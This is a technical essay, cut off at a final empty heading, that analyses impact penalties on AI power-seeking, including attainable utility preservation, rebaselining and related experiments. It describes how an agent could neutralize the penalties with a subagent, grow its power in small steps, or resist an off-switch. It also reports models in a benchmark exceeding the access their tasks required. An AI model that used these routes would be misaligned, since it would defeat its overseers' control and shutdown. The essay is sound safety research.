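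A budget that is too tight is safer than one that is too loose, as long as nobody tries to correct for it. Turner intended designers to start with a small N and raise it gradually until the agent was useful. If a bad estimate of the unit froze the agent, they might have to raise N from 100 to 100,000 before it did anything. If they later restarted the agent and cleared its record, the unit would return to 0.001. No single action can have a penalty above 1, so the most drastic action possible would use 1,000 of the 100,000 units and reduce the agent's utility by 0.01. Designers therefore need to know which unit they are setting N for.

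People may also react differently to the paperclip than to the agent's other actions. In the discussion under the post, one commenter supposed that people understand and accept the reference action, but that any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. If a routine task raises the chance of shutdown by one percentage point and the agent's prospects are good, the task's penalty is about 0.01, or ten paperclips, even if the task is harmless. Turner's penalty is the larger of two figures, one measured immediately and one measured after the agent has waited out its plan. Only the second figure captures most of this effect, but the unit uses the first, so it doesn't rise to compensate. Turner saw this as an advantage, because the agent would avoid anything its overseers might dislike. The commenter doubted that such an agent could do anything useful, and noted that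 a flat penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet nearly all of Turner's listed requirements for an impact measure.

### When doing nothing stops being harmless

The unit is the difference between making a paperclip and doing nothing, so its meaning depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. Very little happens if a cleaning robot does nothing, but a car on a winding road crashes. Measuring from the start of the agent's deployment doesn't necessarily help, since the agent may have taken over from a human driver in a moving car. Lindner and co-authors suggest that experts could design a safe default policy, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider the problem open and think researchers must solve it before anyone uses impact penalties for continuous control.

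Using the paperclip action to set the unit makes the driving case worse. Suppose that missing one step of steering causes a crash that destroys the agent. An agent that spends that step signalling the paperclip device also crashes, so the unit is zero. The zero rule then penalizes steering and every other action except the no-op. If the agent used an old unit of 0.001 instead, steering might have a penalty of 0.9, or 900 units, which would still exceed a budget of 100.

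A reader of the 2018 post raised a similar worry about a car whose penalty scale suits a narrow tunnel but makes it stop dead at the next intersection. Turner replied that a chauffeur agent would build a self-driving car and start it with a single action instead of driving, if it predicted that this would have little impact. That removes the need for continuous control, but the agent then has to judge all the car's later effects before starting it.

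An agent can also move from the cleaning robot's position towards the driver's without anyone redesigning it. For example, when a hospital first uses a system to draft staff rotas, the staff might check everything and be able to manage without it. The system's attainable utility is then 0.8 after a no-op and 0.802 after it publishes a rota, so the penalty is 0.002, or two units. Years later nobody remembers how to write a rota, and if the system missed one, the hospital would probably replace it. Its attainable utility after a no-op is now 0.4, so publishing the same rota counts as self-preservation and incurs a penalty of 402 units.

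Turner was much less worried about the choice of default. After proposing in 2020 to divide by the disadvantage of inaction, Turner wrote that even a random action would probably work as the baseline, and that trouble would come only from an action that systematically helped the agent get more reward. This doesn't contradict Lindner and co-authors, who are concerned with whether the default is safe to carry out, whereas Turner was asking whether it would hide a gain in power. A random action on a highway could cause a crash without hiding a gain in power.

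A mature agent's no-op may fail Turner's test as well. If the agent has set up a program that buys more computing time every hour, doing nothing lets the purchases continue. The penalty covers launching the program if the agent looks far enough ahead, but it doesn't cover the later growth, which is part of the default.

By the 2021 AXRP interview, Turner thought that a good no-op keeps open the important options for whatever goal people later give the agent, though he said this wasn't the full story. For small worlds where the main danger is breaking things, he suggested a default policy that greedily maximizes power, but he warned against using it in the real world. Filan suggested a policy that only maintains power, which Turner thought was probably better. Both defaults would fail on the sushi belt, because the agent would stop the dish from leaving. Turner had also considered a default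 in which the agent presses a button to ask engineers to inspect its plan, then waits a month or two. The engineers would shut the agent down if they disliked the plan, so the default would include their judgement.

Other researchers have tied the default to people or to a contract. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy, in which the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. The proposal was meant for judging performance. Used as a baseline, the value would depend on the human's skill instead of the agent's, so it would not change as the agent improved, but it could still change if the hospital staff forgot how to write rotas.

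*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme for pricing the risks of AI agents' actions. It pairs each intended action with a safe default, the available action that serves the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. For sending a payment, the default might be drafting the payment for approval. The contract fixes these pairings in advance so that the operator can't lower the price by choosing a different default after seeing it. These defaults stay sensible as the agent's role changes, but someone has to extend the contract whenever the agent learns to do something new.

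*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the plain no-op, comparing each action with one step of inaction.

### When acting and not acting come out equal

The most serious objection is that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can affect what it could achieve both after acting and after pausing, and so can make the two equal. This is a problem with the comparison itself, so no choice of unit answers it. Turner credits the objection to a commenter called Ofer, and Stuart Armstrong later stated it in general terms.

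Suppose the agent spends 100 steps building a far more powerful subagent to pursue its task. It programs the subagent to block the agent for one step before starting work if the agent finishes on schedule, and to start immediately if the agent pauses once and finishes a step late. The subagent starts work at step 102 in both cases, so building and pausing lead to the same attainable utility at every step, and the penalty stays at about zero. Once the subagent exists, similar restrictions can keep later penalties at zero too.

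Zero divided by 0.001 or by 0.000001 is still zero units. The zero rule offers some protection, but only against restrictions that also equalize the paperclip and the no-op, since these would bring the unit to zero and halt the agent.

In 2018, Turner tried to prevent such tricks by adding a rule that applies the 1.01 penalty to any action that doesn't raise the agent's attainable task utility compared with doing nothing. Building the subagent would fail this test, because pausing leads to the same result. But the rule relies on actions being small. Turner acknowledged that if a single action could be as large as going to the store and buying food, a plan might pass the test while including steps meant only to lower the penalty.

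In 2020, after making the agent's own task reward the auxiliary goal, Turner argued that an agent had little reason to build a subagent that limited how much reward it could get, since it would lose the reward it wanted. This argument doesn't cover Ofer's subagent, which earns the reward itself. Armstrong argued that an agent able to add arbitrary restrictions to its future actions can redefine its own attainable utility. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. Other objections that had looked fatal had turned out to be fixable design choices, and Turner expected the same here, but conceded that the problem had survived every other improvement, which was some evidence that it was harder.

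Armstrong found that with the stepwise baseline, a subagent can neutralize every type of penalty considered. With a baseline that runs from the agent's first step, the subagent mostly neutralizes penalties on gaining power, but not penalties on losing it.

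## What have experiments on penalized agents shown?

Several groups have trained agents under a penalty on side effects or power, and others have measured power in language models without penalizing it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that penalizes power while deliberately varying the agent's capability. The existing results still provide some indirect evidence about drift.

### Five small grid worlds

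Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five grid worlds. In four of them, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Depending on the world, it can cause a side effect on the way by permanently wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, or stopping a pallet that is moving towards someone. In the fifth, the agent earns the reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting the vase back. A side effect took 2 points off the agent's performance score but not off its reward, so the agent had no direct information about the deduction.

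The agent first acted at random for 4,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each. For another 2,000 episodes, it mostly chose the action with the highest penalized value, but acted at random about one time in five. Throughout, it was learning its value estimates for both the task and thirty random auxiliary goals, so its early penalties were based on poor estimates.

This probably had little effect on the final behaviour. The random phase gave the agent up to 80,000 steps of practice in worlds with only dozens of states and five actions, and the penalty couldn't influence its choices during that time. Turner and colleagues also set the learning rate to 1, so each update replaced the old estimate, including any error left by an early penalty. They averaged performance over 50 trials and tallied what the trained agents did, but did not report the penalty's size at different stages of learning.

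In the sweep over the penalty weight λ, the agent caused side effects on the crate level when λ was small. On every level with a goal square, it never reached the goal when λ was above 1, where the penalty for ending the episode outweighs the reward.

The upper limit can't drift, because ending the episode always gives a penalty ratio of 1. If the agent in the earlier example had underestimated its two attainable utilities as 1 and 2 instead of 4 and 6, the ratio would still be 1 (3/3 instead of 10/10). The lower limit can drift, because wedging a crate removes only some of what the agent could attain, and the ratio depends on how well the agent estimates the rest.

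The sweep over the discount factor γ comes closest to varying the accuracy of the agent's auxiliary value estimates. Performance on the crate level was best at about 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra experience needed to learn the auxiliary values. With the same amount of training, an agent with a higher γ would have had less accurate estimates and so a less reliable penalty. But changing γ also changes what the agent values, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

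They also compared the learner with agents that planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world. The planner with the full penalty got the best possible outcome on all five levels, while the learner failed the off-switch level. This comparison doesn't isolate capability either, because the planner used the learner's auxiliary values and looked several steps ahead when calculating the penalty. Turner later used the off-switch level to test the rescaled penalty, again by varying λ.

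### What the convergence proof leaves out

The proof that the penalty converges starts by assuming that learning has nearly finished, so every auxiliary estimate is close to its final value. The raw penalty is a sum of differences between those estimates, so it must be close to its final value too. The proof then bounds the error in the ratio of the raw penalty to the reference, but only if the errors in both are smaller than the reference's lowest final value.

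Moderate estimation errors can change the calculated ratio substantially. In the earlier example, the true ratio is 0.15. If each of the four estimates can be wrong by up to 0.5, the agent could calculate a ratio anywhere from 0 to about 0.39. The theorem guarantees that this range eventually shrinks to a point, but we can't tell from it how quickly, or whether the penalty will be too high or too low in the meantime.

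### SafeLife

In their 2020 follow-up, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. SafeLife levels have billions of possible states. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells, and the side effect is disturbing green patterns. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 points.

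This penalty has a single auxiliary goal and no reference quantity. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random to collect images of the game. Turner and colleagues used these images to train a network that compresses each one into a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, they trained a second network to estimate the auxiliary Q-values.

They then froze the second network and trained the penalized agent for 3.9 million steps. Pseudocode in the paper's appendix appears to alternate between training the two, but the text describes two separate phases and lists simultaneous training as future work.

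Freezing the estimates keeps the penalty for a given action in a given state from changing as the agent learns. But the penalty also gradually stops reflecting what the agent can do, because the frozen network estimates how well a policy trained for a million steps would do, while the agent keeps learning. If the agent discovers a new technique, the penalty won't account for what the technique would let it achieve.

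During training, the penalty weight λ rose linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. Turner and colleagues explain that a high λ early on would make the agent choose inaction before it had time to adapt. The schedule depended only on the number of steps, whereas Overman and Bayati adjust λ during their 2026 experiments. Because λ grew a hundredfold while the agent was learning, the training curves don't separate the effect of the agent's growing skill from that of the heavier penalty.

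The method worked fairly well. Here is how it compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with randomly spawning cells | 111% | 39% |

A separate sweep on the easy building task varied the final value of λ:

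| Final λ | Side effect score | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

At the highest penalty setting, the agent stopped moving. At a setting of 0.1, it caused about half the side effects of the unpenalized agent, compared with 28% in the main experiment on the same task. Turner and colleagues note that the results depended on which levels the game happened to generate.

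The missing reference may also have contributed to the variation. The researchers warn that auxiliary reward isn't comparable across trials, because each trial learns its own. A network whose values were twice as large would double every penalty, as if λ had been 0.2 instead of 0.1. The same λ could therefore have been mild in one trial and strict in another, even before any change in capability.

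Poorly learned estimates seem to weaken the penalty. When Turner and colleagues used more numbers to summarize each image, the auxiliary rewards became harder to learn, and side effects tended to increase. Adding auxiliary goals had a less predictable effect. With one, two, four and eight goals, the side effect scores were 2.19, 2.42, 3.77 and 1.27, but the agent with eight goals earned almost no reward. In the grid worlds, five goals were enough and adding more did no harm. The difference surprised Turner and colleagues, who couldn't explain it.

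### Power in text games

Experiments with language models usually measure power differently. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) contains 134 text-based games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Annotators labelled the scenarios for four kinds of power: physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence. An agent's power score is the total of these quantities over a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs.

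Researchers then express the score as a percentage of the average that an agent choosing at random gets over 1,000 playthroughs. This baseline and the annotations stay the same as models improve, so a higher score means that the agent gained more power in the games, not that it changed its own estimate of what it could achieve.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran several agents on ten of the games. An agent trained only to earn points scored 164 for power and collected about 30% of the available points, compared with 12% for the random agent. A language model, LLaMA 2 7B, scored 101 for power, but this is weak evidence of restraint because it collected only 13% of the points, little better than the random agent.

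Comparing a better player's power with a random agent's can't show whether the player takes more than it needs. Suppose the random agent accumulates 50 units of power in a game, and a good ending requires 120. A player that reaches the ending with 125 units scores 250% of the random agent's total, while a clumsy one that collects 75 units and fails scores 150%. The better player scores much higher even though it took only 5 more units than necessary. If models become better at the games, their scores may rise even if they are no more inclined to seek power for its own sake.

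Pan and colleagues also trained an agent with a numerical penalty that covered power. A classifier predicted whether each action was harmful, including whether it sought power, and the training algorithm subtracted a fixed amount from the Q-value of any action whose predicted harm exceeded a threshold. In the comparison by Mujtaba and colleagues, the penalty lowered the agent's power score from 164 to 106, and the agent kept 93% of its points.

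A fixed deduction can still have a different effect as the agent learns. Suppose a beginner expects 2.5 points from a harmful action and 2 from a harmless one. Deducting 1 point for the harmful action makes it choose the harmless one. Once it learns to follow up on both actions, it might expect 25 and 20 points, and the same deduction would no longer change its choice. Mujtaba and colleagues report only the trained agents' scores, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

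### Estimates that change with the model

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) varied agents' capability in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of action affects which states it reaches later. They estimated it from records of agents doing puzzles, browsing websites and handling customer service requests, without using the agents' goals or rewards.

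The estimate generally rose with model size and with newer releases, although among the open models only the Qwen2.5 family showed a clear trend with size. On airline customer service tasks, Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters had estimates of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to think step by step, empowerment in a grid puzzle fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

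If this estimate had been used as a penalty with a fixed λ, the largest model would have been penalized about 25% more than the smallest on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the order reversed, and the penalty would have been heaviest for the least competent model. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls and got varied error messages back, which the estimator counted as influence over the world.

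The estimates were also higher for actions that gave an agent real access. In one test, an agent had to find a password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure shows how rough the estimates are. Song and colleagues propose using the measure for monitoring and did not train any model to reduce it.

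### How much power does the task need?

Some researchers measure power-seeking against what the task requires instead of against a random agent. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, system administration jobs on a Linux machine, and counted a model as power-seeking when it went beyond the minimum access or resources a job required. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 completed tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of those 51. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok-4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had cleared, so the true rates could be a little higher.

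The rate of power-seeking was 8.7% on tasks that took a model 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on those that took five or fewer. A more capable model might finish the same tasks in fewer turns and show less power-seeking only because the tasks are easier for it. Conversely, Grok-4 Fast had the lowest rate partly because it gave up early on hard tasks.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) penalized agents during training for exceeding the authority each task allowed. For each task, they set a limit on six kinds of authority, such as writing files, reaching outside systems and reading secrets. If a task only asks the model to read a bug report and suggest a fix, for example, editing a file exceeds the limit. Automatic checks measured the excess, which entered the reward with a weight of −0.20, compared with 0.60 for completing the task.

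In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 1,500 tasks. On 500 other tasks, the share of attempts in which it succeeded safely rose from 64% to 98%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the other two training runs reached only about 86%, compared with 98% for the best one.

Because the checks cover what the model did, its estimate of its own prospects doesn't affect the penalty, and a weak model and a strong one get the same deduction for the same action. But the penalty doesn't account for what the model could do next, so an action within the limits gets no deduction even if a capable model could use it to gain far more influence later. Tu and Tu didn't test this, since they trained only one size of model.

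*RLVP: Penalize the Path, Reward the Outcome* (2026) also penalizes actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. With the penalty but no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run, much as the SafeLife agent froze at high λ.

No published research appears to describe a deployed language model trained with a numerical penalty on its attainable utility or empowerment. Developers may have tried such a penalty without publishing the results.

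### What would a test of drift look like?

A direct test would keep the actions fixed and change only the agent. Researchers could save copies of an agent at several stages of training and have each copy estimate its attainable utilities for the same situations and actions. With λ fixed, they could record the raw penalty and the reference separately to see which one changes.

The grid worlds would be an easy place to start, because researchers can calculate the true values there and distinguish a mistaken estimate from a real gain in ability. SafeLife would allow a harder test if the auxiliary network trained for different lengths of time, say half a million, one million and three million steps, before the penalty began. Neither would show what happens when an agent finds an option that its designers didn't know about, since both have a fixed list of actions. Language-model agents would be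 better for that because they can write new tools, but nobody can calculate the true value of everything such an agent might do.

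## Does re-measuring the baseline after a discovery hide growth in power?

Suppose a warehouse robot that fetches boxes discovers that the password it uses to report faults also opens the building's management system, which controls the doors, the ordering accounts and the other robots. The robot's attainable utility for almost any goal jumps, yet its power penalties may stay the same. Each penalty is based on the difference between the value of acting and the value of doing nothing. The robot now uses its new knowledge to calculate both values, so the improvement cancels out.

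### Separating acting from learning

Attainable utility can rise because the agent has moved to a better situation, because it has learned to do more from where it stands, or both. Let V be the attainable utility for one auxiliary goal, and let s and s′ be the situations before and after an action. "Old" and "new" mark the agent's estimates before and after it learned something. Then:

```
V_new(s′) − V_old(s)  =  [V_old(s′) − V_old(s)]  +  [V_new(s′) − V_old(s′)]
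    total rise             what the action did        what learning did
```

The stepwise penalty subtracts the value of the no-op from the value of the action, using the agent's current estimates for both. It never subtracts an old estimate from a new one, so it excludes changes in the estimates that come from learning.

Suppose the robot has a single auxiliary goal. Before the discovery, the no-op is worth 10 and some routine action is worth 10.5. Afterwards they are worth 30 and 31.5. Here are four ways to measure the action, assuming that the starting situation is worth the same as the no-op:

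| Compared with | Calculation | Ratio | Penalty at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The no-op, before the discovery | (10.5 − 10) / 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| The no-op, after the discovery | (31.5 − 30) / 30 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| The starting value, archived before the discovery | (31.5 − 10) / 10 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| The starting situation, re-valued after the discovery | (31.5 − 30) / 30 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Attainable utility has tripled from 10 to 30, but only the estimate archived before the discovery shows the increase. Using the starting situation as the baseline doesn't help if the designers value it with the agent's current estimates, because the improved agent could also have achieved 30 from there.

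The formula above assigns 0.5 of the total rise of 21.5 to the action and 21 to learning. Applying the learning first would instead assign 1.5 to the action and 20 to learning. The split changes because the discovery made the action three times as useful, and there is no neutral way to divide the extra 1 between them. Learning accounts for more than 90% of the rise either way.

Some learning does count in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, where the baseline is the agent's current belief about the world. The penalty is the average change in a set of fixed test utilities between that belief and the agent's belief after it acts and sees a person's reply. If the agent is 90% sure that its off-switch works and the reply makes it only 60% sure, the change for that utility is 0.3, even though the agent never touched the switch. But the test utilities describe the state of the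 world, not what the agent could achieve in it, so the robot's password would count only if one of them covered access to the management system.

### Growth, or power the agent had all along?

The ratio of 0.05 is correct for judging whether this action improved the robot's prospects. The password would have opened the management system on the first day, so in one sense the robot had the power all along. But 2.15 is correct for judging whether the robot can now do more than the robot its designers approved.

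*MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) describes a formal model that makes the distinction precise. The agent can use only the actions it knows about, and it can look for others by playing a special explore action, which never changes the state. If nothing else in the environment changes, exploring and doing nothing therefore lead to the same state. A penalty based on the value of that state would be zero for exploring, even though exploring is the only way the agent gets new options. Designers could include the list of known actions in the state, but the agent would then have to estimate the value of actions it hasn't found yet.

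Turner has defended leaving discoveries out of the penalty. When a reader asked what a penalized agent would do if it gained power unexpectedly, Turner answered that the idea was to penalize only expected gains. The reader worried that an agent that happened to discover how to persuade people of anything could be dangerous to leave running, even if it had never sought the ability. Turner thought that the harm comes from changes in who has power, and that an agent that already has a lot of power and hasn't caused a catastrophe isn't much of a threat compared with the status quo.

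That is a reasonable view of power the agent has been using for some time, but less convincing for a discovery. The robot's password did no harm for months because the robot didn't know what it opened, so those months are no evidence about what the robot will do now that it knows.

Re-measuring does have an important safety benefit. The 2018 post gives the example of an agent that at first believes there is only a 0.1% chance that a person will switch it off, then sees the person getting the off-switch ready. If the agent re-measures, it now expects to achieve nothing after a no-op. Disabling the switch therefore goes over budget, as in the earlier off-switch example, and the agent lets the person switch it off.

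With archived estimates, the same agent would incur almost no penalty for disabling the switch, because doing so would preserve the archived value, which was set when it expected to keep nearly all its abilities. Shutdown would count as a large loss. Turner raised the same objection to using the agent's current situation as the baseline, in the discussion under a post by Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent that is running now and could avoid shutdown would incur a heavy penalty for allowing it. Putting archived values straight into the penalty would therefore expose growth in power but also give the agent a reason to resist being turned off.

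### Growth in small steps

Re-measuring also lowers the total penalty for gradual growth, even when the agent discovers nothing. Suppose each action raises attainable utility by 1% compared with doing nothing, and the gain lasts, so the next no-op starts from the higher level. Each action then incurs a penalty of 0.01λ. After 463 such actions, attainable utility has risen a hundredfold, and the penalties total about 4.6λ. If the designers keep dividing by the starting value instead, the penalties for the same actions total 99λ, because the gains add up to 99 times that value. A single leap to the same level would incur a penalty of 99λ under either rule.

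If power grows in small steps, the total penalty is roughly λ times the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so the penalty for a millionfold rise would be only about 14λ. At λ = 0.67, the penalty for a hundredfold rise is 3.1 units of task reward, and an agent that earned 0.01 per step along the way would earn more than that.

Keeping the smallest past impact unit, as Turner recommended in 2018, works like a fixed reference here, so the total approaches the higher figure.

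Fixing the divisor is much milder than fixing the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the agent would incur a penalty at every step for its whole distance from the starting point. The penalty would be 0.01λ at the first step and about 99λ at the last, for a total of more than 9,000λ. The agent would then keep incurring 99λ per step while doing nothing, creating a strong incentive to give up its gains.

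The stepwise baseline also includes the effects of what an agent has already done, as in the earlier example of the open door and the wind. In Vika's version, an agent accelerates along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian. If the agent looks ahead, it incurs the penalty for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision ever happens. After that, running the light is the default, and the agent would probably incur a penalty for braking.

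Vika prefers to go back to the inaction baseline and rely on a well-designed task reward to prevent offsetting. If no such reward is available and rewards are rare, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward.

How much growth this hybrid exposes would depend on how often rewards arrive. Suppose the designers apply one penalty per interval, measured against the agent's prospects when the baseline last restarted. An agent that earned a single reward, after growing a hundredfold, would incur 99λ. If it earned a reward after each tenfold rise, it would incur 9λ twice, or 18λ. If it earned one at every step, the baseline would restart every step and the total would fall back to 4.6λ, but Vika proposed the hybrid only for rare rewards. None of these versions would expose the power the robot gained from its password if the designers valued the old baseline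 with the robot's new estimates.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a running total that never resets, a "control meter" between 0 and 1 that tracks how much control people have lost. Every action except shutdown raises it by an amount the designers set in advance for that action, plus a little random noise. If they assigned 0.01 to an action, about a hundred repetitions would fill the meter. Because the designers choose these amounts, the meter isn't affected by changes in the agent's estimates, but it also can't respond to a discovery. Logging in to report a fault would have the same assigned amount after the robot learned what else the password opened.

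### Discoveries and the rescaled penalty

Turner's 2020 formula divides an action's gain by the disadvantage of inaction, which is what the agent would lose by wasting one step. A discovery can change that divisor, and the effect depends on whether the new option would still be available after the wasted step.

Suppose an action would improve the agent's prospects by 0.05 and the best available action would improve them by 0.1. Ignoring immediate rewards, the penalty for the smaller action is 0.5λ. The agent then notices that a supplier has mispriced some equipment. The offer is worth 0.4 and will disappear if the agent waits a step. The disadvantage of inaction therefore rises to 0.4, and the penalty for the smaller action falls to 0.125λ, although neither the action nor its effects have changed. Accepting the offer has a penalty of about λ, so a heavily penalized agent might pass it up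 and take the smaller action for a quarter of the usual penalty. One step later, the offer is gone and the penalty for the smaller action is 0.5λ again.

Now suppose the agent finds an option that is also worth 0.4 but remains available after a no-op, like the robot's password. The best attainable value rises by 0.4. With γ at 0.996, the value of doing nothing rises by 0.3984, because the agent can use the option one step later. The disadvantage of inaction therefore rises only from 0.1 to 0.1016, and the penalty for the smaller action falls only from 0.5λ to 0.49λ. The penalty changes a lot after a brief opportunity and hardly at all after a lasting gain in power, although the lasting gain is usually more worrying.

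### Does the penalty discourage self-improvement?

In the 2018 post, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, conjectured that attainable utility preservation steeply penalizes general self-improvement as soon as an agent realizes that improving itself would be useful. The argument was that an improvement is only worth making if it raises the agent's capabilities for at least one step during its planning period. If the agent measures attainable utility over at least that long, the rise will show up for every auxiliary goal. Turner expected the agent to make only the small, task-specific improvements it needed, which would prevent runaway self-improvement. Turner conceded that some exotic improvements might escape the penalty, such as ones that help only with the agent's penalized objective, but thought the rule against actions that don't serve the task would catch them.

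The conjecture holds for an improvement that the agent foresees and chooses, at least when it can't postpone the choice. Suppose the robot's engineers offer it a better planning program today only, and it expects its attainable utility to be 30 with the program and 10 without it. The gain is 2 times the utility without the program, so the penalty at λ = 0.67 is 1.34, more than the reward for an ordinary task.

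If the robot could install the program at any time, the one-step penalty would be much smaller, because the value of the no-op already includes installing the program one step later. Installing now is worth 30 and the no-op is worth 29.88, a difference of 0.12. Dividing that difference by the no-op value gives a ratio of 0.004, so the penalty would be negligible on that scale. In the 2018 scheme, the difference might still amount to many impact units, since the energy in one paperclip is presumably worth even less to the robot than one step of delay.

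The penalty can miss unplanned learning, however. When designers train an agent further, the agent takes no action that the penalty could apply to. The agent also learns from its daily work without choosing to, and what it has learned raises the value of the no-op along with the value of its other actions. The conjecture covers only agents that have realized that improvement would help them, so it does not cover what they learn before then.

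The robot's discovery would be penalized in advance only if the robot expected it, and agents may have good reasons not to expect discoveries. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes a learner that starts out unaware of some states in its environment and becomes aware of each one when it first reaches it. The method assumes that, with high probability, no such state is worth more than the average known state. Very valuable ones may exist, but finding them is risky. An agent that plans on this assumption would see no likely gain in entering unknown states, so its power penalty for entering them would not reflect a gain. A designer worried about power would care most about the rare state that violates the assumption.

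Turner also expected the method to be less reliable for less intelligent agents, because they would fail to model how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected. An early-stage agent is therefore likely to miss the penalty on the improvements that turn it into a later-stage one.

### Can an agent expect its own prospects to rise?

Turner defended re-estimating the impact unit by arguing that an agent never expects to revise its model in any particular direction. This is a standard property of rational belief. If you think there is a 50% chance of rain and are about to check the forecast, your new estimate might be higher or lower, but you expect it to average 50%.

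Attainable utility behaves differently because it depends on the best choice available, and information improves choices. Suppose a door has one of two codes, each equally likely, and the robot gets only one try. Getting through is worth 10, so its attainable utility is 5. The robot then reads a note with the correct code. Its belief that the first code is correct moves to either 100% or 0%, for an average of 50%, as before. But its attainable utility rises to 10 in both cases, because it can now enter whichever code is correct instead of having to guess.

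How much of this rise the robot is penalized for depends on where the note is. If it is in a drawer the robot can open at any time, a robot that plans ahead already values the no-op at 9.96, since it could read the note one step later, and the penalty ratio for reading it now is about 0.004. If a visitor is about to leave with the note, the no-op is worth only 5 and the ratio is 1, so the penalty for reading it is the full λ. A cruder robot, whose estimates leave out everything it might learn, would value both options at 5 and expect no penalty. Its estimate would jump to 10 after it had read the note, when there was no longer an action to penalize.

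Turner's remark also assumes that the agent had some idea of what it might learn. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that spreads its belief over several causal models of its world. When it sees evidence that none of those models can explain, it switches to a different set of beliefs. It doesn't anticipate the switch, and the new beliefs play no part in its decisions until the surprise happens. The paper's example is the story of a colonial governor who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the money, many escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before.

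The governor's beliefs did not include cobra breeding, so the governor could not have averaged over future beliefs that did. The warehouse robot is in the same position if, in all of its models, the password opens only the fault-reporting page. It has no expectation about the discovery, so saying that it expects no shift in either direction doesn't tell us how much its prospects will change.

Halpern and colleagues note that an agent that gives some probability to every possible model would never be surprised in this way. Turner's remark holds for such an agent, but real systems probably fall short of that ideal. Halpern and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people keep one causal hypothesis at a time and adjust it with small changes. If so, people will often meet evidence they had ruled out.

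They also show how an agent can stay wrong indefinitely. They imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun would not rise without it. Since the tribe never skips a day, it never sees evidence against the belief. Similarly, if an agent overestimates how much power an action would give it, a power penalty may keep it from ever trying the action. Re-measuring the baseline will then repeat the mistake each time, because nothing the agent observes contradicts it.

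Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem with the series of posts in which Turner proposed the 2020 formula. The series treats an event as having an impact if it changes how well someone can get what they want. Shah pointed out that an agent's expectations can change only when it fails to predict something perfectly. The perfect planner mentioned earlier knows from the start how much reward it will collect, so it would have no impact by this definition, even if its plan involved taking over the world. Shah did not expect anyone to build such an agent.

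Shah thought that in practice the penalty gets its safety from two other sources. One is the auxiliary goals, because the agent's prospects for goals it isn't pursuing can change even if it predicts everything perfectly. The other is the formula's "dumber" starting point, which treats the agent as if it were about to waste a step before acting well. Shah expected the effect of this starting point to vary a lot between environments.

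The robot's discovery of what its password opens has a large impact by the definition Shah was criticizing, because it is a surprise that changes what the robot expects to achieve. The stepwise formula assigns the discovery no impact, because the robot uses the same knowledge to value both branches being compared. An agent that planned every detail of gathering power would never be surprised, so it would have no impact by the criticized definition, but the stepwise formula could still measure a difference between acting and pausing at each step.

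Turner replied that he wanted to penalize power in the ordinary sense, meaning opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. A large sum of money would count as power even for an agent that had foreseen getting it. Shah saw little difference between this and asking an AI to be nice, but agreed that there was more hope of defining power without referring to people. However, Shah thought such a definition would bring back the problem of the perfect planner.

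Turner's human-level standard would help with rebaselining because it wouldn't change when the agent learned something. It would count a hundredfold increase in money even if the increase came 1% at a time. But it wouldn't count any opportunity that only the agent was clever enough to notice.

### How designers could detect the growth

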